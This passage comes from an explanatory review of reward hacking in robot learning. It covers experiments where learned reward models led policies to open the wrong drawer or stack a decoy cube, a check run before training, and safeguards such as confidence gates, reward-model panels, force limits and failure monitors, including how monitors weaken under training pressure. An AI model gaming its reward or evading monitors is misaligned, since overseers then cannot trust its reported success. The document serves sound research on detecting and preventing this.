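| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.02 | 46% |

Success is the highest-scoring outcome and grows fastest, but opening the wrong drawer grows too, at the expense of the other failures. For a small amount of training, the rule is simple. If c is an outcome,

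rate of growth of log(share of c) = (average score of c) − (average score of all attempts)

where the rate is measured per unit of 1/β. The overall average in the example is about 0.35, and both 0.70 and 0.65 are above it. Robometer's real averages had the same pattern, with 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts.

The changes in individual attempts are consistent with this account. Luo and colleagues trained a second starting policy and compared its attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Over five runs, 302 failures of other kinds became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures.

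Harder optimisation can have a different effect, because the highest scores then matter most. In a restricted version of the drawer experiment, the policy stayed fixed, and training only chose which of 24 random noise patterns the policy used to generate its movements. In one run, training on Robometer increased wrong-object failures from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts and reduced successes from 12 to 4. This is the more familiar kind of over-optimisation, which would be visible in the success rate.

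### A prediction made in advance

The formula needs only the starting policy's attempts and their scores, so Luo and colleagues could use it to make predictions before training. They tested it on a second simulated task, in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stood nearby. Half of the policy's demonstrations showed the decoy being stacked, and the policy mostly chose a cube by position instead of colour.

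In this task, a decoy stack mainly takes the place of a correct one, so the relevant comparison is between their scores. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position. With the red cube in the first position and a nearly red decoy in the second, correct stacks averaged 0.55 and decoy stacks 0.67, so Luo and colleagues predicted that decoy stacks would increase. With the cubes swapped, correct stacks averaged 0.73 and decoy stacks 0.52, so they predicted no increase.

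In the third arrangement, the red cube was in the first position again, but training alternated between the nearly red decoy and a blue one. Robometer gave low scores to blue stacks. Since the policy chose the same position for both decoy colours, the combined scores favoured the red cube's position.

| Position of red cube | Decoy | Predicted increase? | Wrong-object stacks before training | After training |
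|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nearly red | Yes | 20% | 69% |
| Second | Nearly red | No | 18% | 0% |
| First | Nearly red or blue | No | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were right. In the first arrangement, training on true success removed the wrong-object stacks, which showed that the task was learnable and that the learned reward had caused the problem. In the other two arrangements, Robometer raised success to 88% and 84%. Whether the reward model helped or harmed training on this task therefore depended on how the cubes were arranged.

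### A check before training

Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check that a developer can make before any reinforcement learning:

1. Run the starting policy. They used between 120 and 512 attempts.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure. A simulator can do this from the positions of the objects, and on hardware a person can watch the videos.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
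4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

The check correctly predicted the result of all nine main experiments. Seven of the predictions were made before training and two afterwards. On videos of the real arm running the starting policy, Robometer's scores averaged 0.59 for wrong-object failures and 0.10 for all attempts, so the check would have flagged the problem there too. Successes averaged only 0.34, so the error is not just an effect of simulated images.

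The fourth step requires knowing what the attempts compete with. Luo and colleagues compared wrong-object failures with all attempts for the drawers, but only with correct stacks for the cubes. When the red cube was in the second position, decoy stacks averaged 0.52 and all attempts averaged 0.34, so the drawer rule would have rejected a reward that worked well. A developer has to understand how the policy makes its choices before relying on the check.

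The check also covers only failures that someone has labelled and that the starting policy already produces. Reinforcement learning can create behaviour that does not appear in the starting policy's attempts. For the same reason, the formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size. For the second drawer policy, it predicted that success would rise by 4.1 points, and the measured rise was 8.4.

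### Putting the other objects back

Training more gently does not fix a reward that fails the check, because wrong-object failures grew at every stage of training that Luo and colleagues measured. They also tried subtracting Robometer's score for the wrong drawer's instruction from its score for the correct drawer's instruction. The resulting score ranked wrong-object failures above successes, because the model hardly distinguishes between the two drawers.

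The repair that worked edits the images before Robometer scores them. After each simulated attempt, a program restores the recorded states, moves every object that the instruction does not mention back to its starting position, and renders the images again. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new images show an unchanged cabinet, and the attempt receives little reward.

With this reward, drawer success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points, almost the same as with the true opening. In the cube arrangement where Robometer had done harm, wrong-object stacks fell from 20% to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the repaired policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies. Success rates were about the same.

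Luo and colleagues also rendered the pictures a second time without moving anything back, and wrong-object failures increased as before, so the difference came from moving the objects back. A cruder rule, which gave no reward if any other object had moved by more than 1 mm, reduced successes on the drawers from 88 to 25 out of 512 attempts. The robot had nudged another drawer in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, so the rule withheld the reward from nearly all of them.

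The repair needs no outcome labels, but it does need a simulator that can restore its state and a list of the objects each instruction refers to. A robot learning on hardware has only the recorded video. The edited pictures also hide side effects, so the repair stops rewarding the robot for moving the wrong object but does not discourage it from doing so. If the robot opens the middle drawer and pulls out the upper one as well, the edited pictures show a perfect attempt. The same would be true if it knocked over a vase.

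Labels, where available, offer another solution. Luo and colleagues trained a small success classifier on 384 labelled drawer attempts and multiplied its output by Robometer's score. From the second starting policy, this raised success by 15.5 points, but wrong-object failures stayed about the same. The classifier alone did equally well, so adding Robometer's score gave no measurable benefit.

### Does accuracy predict a safe result?

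Lee and colleagues conclude that progress on their benchmark is a meaningful guide to usefulness on robots. Luo and colleagues conclude that neither a model's overall accuracy nor a rising success rate shows whether a policy has learned to act on the wrong object. These conclusions are compatible, because Lee and colleagues measured success, while Luo and colleagues also counted how often the robot acted on the wrong object. Both learned rewards in Luo and colleagues' experiments also made the robot succeed more often.

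The correlation of 0.83 also comes only from comparing versions of one reward model, each tested on attempts at the same tasks that the policies went on to learn. Gumbsch and colleagues failed to train anything with RoboReward, which shows that a good average result can be a poor guide to how a reward model handles unfamiliar images. There is no general theoretical guarantee either. Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Fluri and colleagues showing that a learned reward with a low error can still produce a poor policy.

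In the restricted drawer experiments, a more specific accuracy test, the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures, hardly predicted how much those failures would increase, with a correlation of 0.10. The amount by which those failures' scores exceeded the average for all attempts predicted the increase much better, with a correlation of 0.80. That average depends on what the starting policy does, so the reward model has to be tested on attempts by the policy it will train.

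For now, a developer can expect a more accurate reward model to raise success on tasks like those it was tested on, but has to measure separately, without the reward model, whether the robot has also learned to handle the wrong objects. It is uncertain how common this problem is. Across the restricted versions of both tasks, which also included an older reward model, wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 29 settings. The full training experiments covered only two simulated tasks, and the starting policies succeeded in less than a quarter of attempts.

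Under the formula, better starting policies may be less vulnerable. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time, with the failures split equally between wrong objects and everything else. With the illustrative scores used above, the average is 0.67. Wrong-object failures score 0.65, which is below average, so a small amount of training would make them rarer. If the reward model scored wrong-object failures higher than successes, as Robometer did for the second drawer policy, these failures would still become more common.

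## Why reward hacking is hard to detect on physical robots, and which safeguards have been tested

Luo and colleagues could count wrong-drawer failures because their simulator recorded how far each drawer had moved. On a physical robot, researchers have to infer what happened from cameras and other sensors, often the same cameras that supply the reward model's images. If those cameras give a misleading view, the reward and the check on it can be wrong in the same way.

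### What the cameras miss

The simplest check tests the final state, such as whether a mug is on a coaster. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, points out that such a test needs the object's exact position. A physics engine supplies that position, but a camera gives only an estimate, so these tests are mostly confined to simulation.

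Images don't show some of what matters, such as force and wear. A gripper holding a glass looks much the same whether the grip is firm or about to slip. Robometer judges an attempt from eight frames, so it can also miss brief events. If the frames are spaced evenly over 30 seconds, they are more than four seconds apart, and a half-second knock can fall between two of them.

A developer can let a policy fail thousands of times in simulation and count the failures. On hardware, one wrong movement can break the robot or hurt someone, so a check may have to stop the attempt before anyone knows how it would have ended.

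Trials on real robots are also slow, which makes rare failures hard to find. Luo and colleagues ran 120 trials on a real arm for each reward. Success was 2.5 percentage points lower when the reward came from Robometer than when it came from the true drawer opening, but the 95% interval runs from about 13 points lower to 8 points higher. The increase in wrong-object failures was detectable because these had nearly tripled. By a standard calculation (5% significance, 80% power), detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4% would take about 1,140 trials of each policy, or 38 hours of robot time per policy at two minutes per trial.

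### High scores for attempts that people reject

A reward model may not penalise a failure even when the failure is visible. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared three reward models with human judgments: Robo-Dopamine, GVL with GPT-5 as its vision-language model, and a version of ReWiND trained on successful demonstrations and altered copies of them.

The videos came from RoboArena, a project in which an evaluator chooses a task and several unidentified policies attempt it on the same robot from similar starting positions. The evaluator scores each attempt from 0 to 100, then compares two of them and explains which was better. Tian and colleagues summed each model's scores over an attempt and checked how often the totals ranked two attempts in the same order as the evaluator's scores, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

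The models agreed with the evaluators on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking and placing objects. Agreement fell to the low or middle 60s for pouring and for turning objects to a new position, and to between 52% and 62% for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard.

In one video, a robot had to lift a lid with both hands and put it down without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high scores. In a second video, a robot spilled nuts beside the plate it was pouring them onto, while the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

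The claim that these models are too generous rests mainly on such examples, because the percentages measure only ranking. Some of the disagreement may also come from adding up scores across frames, which can favor a long, stalled attempt over a quick, successful one. With a progress score, an attempt that stalls at 50% for 100 frames totals 50, while one that rises steadily to 100% in 40 frames totals about 20. The study used recorded attempts, so it doesn't show what a policy would learn from these scores.

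Tian and colleagues answer the objection that the real problem is missing information, such as force, touch and sound, by pointing out that people judge these attempts accurately without force or touch readings. This is a good answer for visible collisions and spills. But their test used human judgment as the standard, so a failure that both the human evaluator and the model missed would have counted as agreement.

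### Laboratory cases and field incidents

The documented cases of reward hacking on real arms come from laboratories, not from robots in ordinary use. They include the Sawyer arm that moved its gripper to the target without draping the cloth and the Franka arm that opened the wrong drawer. The Franka arm had learned its behaviour in simulation, and some definitions would not count it as reward hacking.

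To attribute a field incident to reward hacking, an investigator would need to know which reward the developer used and show that training on it had made the behaviour more common. A robot may knock over a glass because of a worn gripper, a badly placed camera or a habit copied from a demonstration. Outsiders can rarely tell which cause is responsible, because training details and failure recordings are seldom public. Tian and colleagues note that even in autonomous driving, recordings of dangerous failures are largely proprietary. The lack of incidents attributed to reward hacking is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't occur in deployed robots.

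### Why training needs a more accurate reward than filtering

A safeguard that works on recorded attempts may fail during training. Liang and colleagues state as a rule that a reward model needs to be more accurate as the optimisation pressure on it grows. Wan and colleagues similarly distinguish four uses of a score.

| Use | Where the attempts come from | What an error can cause |
|---|---|---|
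| Filtering recordings | Existing data, collected without the score | The policy imitates a failure |
| Ranking attempts or policies | Policies that did not train on the score | A developer chooses the wrong policy |
| Reward for training | A policy that searches for high scores | The policy earns the score without doing the task |
| Deciding whether a robot may continue | The running policy, judged within milliseconds | Damage to the robot |

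Suppose a reward model gives full marks to one kind of failed attempt, which makes up one in 1,000 of a policy's attempts. A developer who filters 1,000 recordings will keep about one of these failures, which will hardly affect the trained policy. The chance that the failure occurs at least once in N independent attempts is

1 − 0.999^N

If a failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring on each attempt, the chance that it occurs at least once is 1% in 10 attempts, 63% in 1,000 and more than 99% in 5,000, which is about as many as Luo and colleagues' policies made in training. Once the failure has occurred, reinforcement learning can make it more common.

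Filtering is safe in this example because the error is rare. If wrong-object attempts made up a fifth of the recordings and the reward model accepted all of them, they would remain in the filtered data and the policy would learn to imitate them.

Gao and colleagues measured how far a language model can be optimised against a learned reward before the true score falls. Wan and colleagues, whose search for papers ended in early July 2026, call this question largely undeveloped in robotics. Luo and colleagues' experiments appeared after that search but cover only two tasks.

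The evidence for a safeguard depends on whether researchers tested it while training a policy. They have done this with confidence gates, penalties for leaving a trusted policy, human takeovers, and reward models that had learned from failures. They tested failure monitors such as SAFE on policies that had not been trained against the monitor.

### Real failures in the training data

Tian and colleagues urge companies and laboratories to release data from failures in routine work instead of discarding it. They also recommend supplementing this data with simulated failures.

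To test the idea, they gave GVL examples of failures in its prompt, without retraining it:

1. Written descriptions of common failures at the task made little difference.
2. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking, placing and pushing, but not on the hardest ones.
3. Adding a score for every moment of the failed attempt brought an improvement of about 10%, even for pouring and tool use.

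Nobody had labelled the failures moment by moment, so Tian and colleagues used GVL to generate the scores. They ran it ten times on the same two attempts, kept a set of scores that matched the evaluator's ranking, and used the worse attempt's scores as the example.

The descriptions and videos came from the same tasks as the test, so the gain may be smaller on a task with no recorded failures. Tian and colleagues did not train a policy on the improved scores. Robometer's training data included failed attempts, but policies trained on its scores still opened the wrong drawer more often. Training on real failures improves a reward model, but the data apparently has to include the particular mistake that a policy could be rewarded for.

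### Rewarding only confident progress

A reward model could also withhold its reward when it is uncertain. Tian and colleagues doubt that this can replace failure data, because with only successes as data, there is no way to measure how often the model mistakes a failure for a success. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless tests this approach with a method that uses no recorded failures.

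RARM needs one successful demonstration of the task. It cuts the video into short overlapping clips and gives each clip j a progress value q_j between 0 and 1, according to its position in the video. A network trained on ordinary videos then compares the robot's latest movement with every clip. If j is the best match and g its match score, the estimated progress p is

p_new = q_j, if g ≥ δ_j and q_j > p_old

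p_new = p_old, otherwise

Yang and colleagues set the threshold δ_j, which is the confidence gate, in advance by comparing the demonstration with itself. The robot receives a reward of 1 whenever p rises and 0 otherwise. It can't collect reward by moving back and forth, as the simulated bicycle did, because p never falls and each reward requires a new maximum.

Yang and colleagues used the reward to improve π0 on a real two-armed robot by training a small policy to choose the noise from which π0 generates its movements. The table gives successes out of 30 test attempts, before practice and after 90 practice attempts with each reward.

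| Task | Before practice | Success or failure only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Take an eraser out of a box | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Pass an object between the arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

RARM also did best overall on nine simulated tasks, although every method also received the true success signal in those tests. Removing the gate lowered success on both simulated tasks where Yang and colleagues tried it, and an overly strict gate also hurt performance because it withheld deserved rewards. When they compared one failed and one successful attempt at folding cloth, the failed attempt received half as much reward as the successful one if the gate was used, and 1.89 times as much if it was not.

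These results show that a gated reward can train a better policy, but not how often the policy still earned reward for a failure, because Yang and colleagues report only success rates. RARM never takes back progress, so a robot that drops an object keeps the reward it has already earned. Its developers also expect trouble with repetitive tasks, where similar scenes occur at different stages, and with details that are hard to see, such as grip. As Liang and colleagues point out, nobody has tested whether the gate closes when the camera doesn't show the decisive moment.

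### Several reward models instead of one

Another way to detect uncertainty is to score each attempt with several reward models and use a conservative result, such as the lowest score. If three models give an attempt 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the robot receives a reward of 0.2. To get a high reward for a bad attempt, a policy then has to find one that all three models score too highly.

Wan and colleagues describe MOPO, a related method for learned simulators. It trains several models of the robot's surroundings and lowers the reward wherever their predictions are uncertain. This protects a policy from errors in the predicted physics, but the reward itself can still be wrong.

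Indirect evidence suggests that different robot reward models can share errors. On the drawer task, Robometer and RoboReward both gave wrong-object failures and successes nearly the same scores, so taking the lower of the two models' scores would probably not have helped distinguish them.

Wan and colleagues propose using other models as a check instead of a reward. A developer scores the policy before and after training, once with the model it trained on and once with a panel of models it has never trained on, and then calculates

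transfer = (gain according to the panel) / (gain according to the training model)

If the training model's average score rises by 0.30 and the panel's rises by 0.06, the ratio is 0.2, so only a fifth of the gain appears in the panel's scores.

Luo and colleagues' results show how such a panel could be misled. Some of their policies were trained on RoboReward but not on Robometer, so Robometer can serve as a one-judge panel for them. Its average score rose by 0.057 for these policies and by 0.062 for policies trained on the true drawer opening, even though wrong-object failures rose far more in the RoboReward-trained policies. A useful panel needs at least one judge that uses a different source of information.

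### Force, contact and separate safety limits

A force or contact sensor can provide a separate safety check, with a rule that compares its reading to a limit set in advance by an engineer. If the limit is 20 newtons, a peak force of 15 newtons gives a margin of +5, and a peak of 30 newtons gives −10. This check is useful because a robot can complete its task unsafely. Wan and colleagues report that, across benchmarks that measure safety separately, policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

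A contact sensor on a physical robot might supply the kind of direct signal that helped Tien and colleagues' simulated arm learn to scratch an itch. Other checks still depend on a simulator. SafeManip, for example, uses the simulator's record of the scene to test whether an attempt breaks a safety rule, and leaves a version for real robots to future work.

A safety check can also block a movement before it happens. Thumm and Althoff trained a simulated arm beside a simulated person whose movements came from recordings of people. Their program allowed a movement only if the arm could still stop before the person could come within its reach. The policy also learned better because dangerous collisions no longer ended its attempts early.

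Such a check limits the harm a policy can do, even if the reward is wrong. It can't detect a harmless failure, such as gently opening the wrong drawer. A touch sensor would also register much the same contact on either drawer's handle.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty for departing from an accepted policy prevented a collapse in true reward during training, but only in simulation.

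The drawer experiment shows a limit of this approach. Luo and colleagues used the KL divergence to measure how far each trained policy had moved from its starting policy. The policies trained on Robometer had moved about as far as those trained on rewards that did not increase wrong-object failures. Distance alone could not identify the policies that failed more often, because the starting policy already opened the wrong drawer at times, and doing so more often was not a large departure. The penalty therefore works best against mistakes that the starting policy rarely makes.

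### Failure monitors and human stops

A runtime monitor is meant to predict a failure early enough to stop the robot. SAFE (2025) uses the internal activity of a vision-language-action model, which differs between successful and failed attempts. A small network turns this activity into a failure score, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold that changes during the attempt.

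The threshold comes from a method called conformal prediction. A developer runs the policy until it has, say, 100 successful attempts and sets the threshold so that only about five of them would have raised an alarm. In later attempts of the same kind, the monitor should interrupt about 5% of those that would have succeeded. The guarantee covers only false alarms and doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses. The guarantee may not hold for tasks that were not among the original attempts.

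Wan and colleagues argue that the guarantee holds for a fixed policy but weakens for one trained against the monitor, because further training changes what the policy attempts. They also point out that scores based on a policy's own activity measure how familiar a behaviour is to the policy, not whether it succeeds. Reward hacking could be especially hard to catch with these scores, since training has made the hacking behaviour common.

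A person can stop the robot without relying on any of these scores, and HIL-SERL used this safeguard while training policies on real robots. The person has to watch closely, and the safeguard works only for failures they notice in time.

Several systems reduce the work of supervision by having the robot ask for help. With ThriftyDAgger, the robot asks when a situation is unfamiliar or likely to end in failure, within a limit on how often it may interrupt the person. Its tests included a physical robot. Reward-DAgger uses Robometer's scores to decide when to ask. If Robometer scores opening the wrong drawer as if it were the right one, the robot may never ask for help.
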